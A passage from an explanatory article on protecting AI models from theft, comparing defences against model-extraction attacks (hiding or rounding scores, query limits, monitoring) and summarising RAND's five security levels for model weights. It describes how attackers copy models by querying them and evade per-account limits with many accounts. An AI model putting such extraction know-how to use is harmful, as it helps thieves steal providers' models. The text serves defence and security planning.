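| Answer | What the attacker recovers | Queries | Cost to the insurer's staff |
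|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 2, −1 and 0.5 | 3 | None |
| Rounded to two decimals | 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49 | 3 | Almost none |
| Rounded to one decimal | 1.8, −0.8 and 0.4 | 3 | Many claims get the same score |
| "Check" or "don't check" | Only the ratios between them | About 24 | Staff can't rank claims at all |

Rounding the probabilities to two decimals has little effect on users or attackers. Hiding them hinders attackers more, but if the model marks 300 claims for checking and investigators have time for only 50, the investigators can't tell which are the most suspicious. The insurer could avoid this by showing probabilities to investigators and only the label to everyone else.

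The measurements on larger models show the same pattern. Without scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, and Carlini and colleagues about 15 times as many. Hiding scores would take them away from customers who use them to judge how sure a model is or whether the provider has replaced it. It also doesn't prevent distillation, which can use ordinary text.

Providers can protect hidden reasoning with less harm to customers, because customers aren't supposed to see it. OpenAI reported a large drop in the share of attempts that succeeded, from about half to under 1%. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the two figures come from different models, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference.

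A query limit works only if the attack needs many queries. With a limit of 100 a day, copying Tramèr and colleagues' small neural network, which took 11,125 queries, would take almost four months, but their average logistic model, which took 41, could be copied on the first day. The limit would also restrict legitimate users, such as an office that checks 500 claims a day. RAND recommends limits for each set of credentials, but attackers can open more accounts. The fraudulent accounts in the campaign that Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have affected the average account.

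Monitoring can connect accounts that behave alike, and Anthropic's report suggests that it can uncover a large campaign, but by then the operators already had millions of answers. Monitoring is unlikely to detect three ordinary questions about claims. It also requires the provider to keep and examine logs of customers' queries, and a thief who steals those logs may not need to query the model. RAND's experts were generally unsure how well AI-specific defences would work, so the advice to monitor queries rests more on judgement than on measurements.

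### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts these and many other measures into five security levels, based on which attackers a system can probably withstand. The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures added |
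|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Minimal permissions, multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, frequent updates, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, query limits, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
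| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolated storage networks, response times that reveal nothing, eight layers |

Many of the leaks in trackers and inference servers call for measures from the first two levels, such as installing updates promptly and granting minimal permissions. RAND's experts also agreed most about these levels. RAND generally advises organisations to get one level working well before they invest in the next, and warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If the insurer bought chips for confidential computing but left a second copy of its model on an open Ollama server, a thief could steal that copy instead.

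The higher levels are more speculative. Some experts thought level 3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, but others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND offers the levels as a starting point, not a complete standard, and concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

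Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, dated March 2026, turns level 5 of the framework into detailed requirements for buildings, hardware, staff and networks. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on work that must begin years in advance, and leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A later RAND report applies a similar five-level scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

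Neither the 2024 levels nor the draft standard includes independent ratings of individual developers. Some developers may lack even the basic measures. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become less common. A developer that does this has not met level 2, however advanced its other security is.
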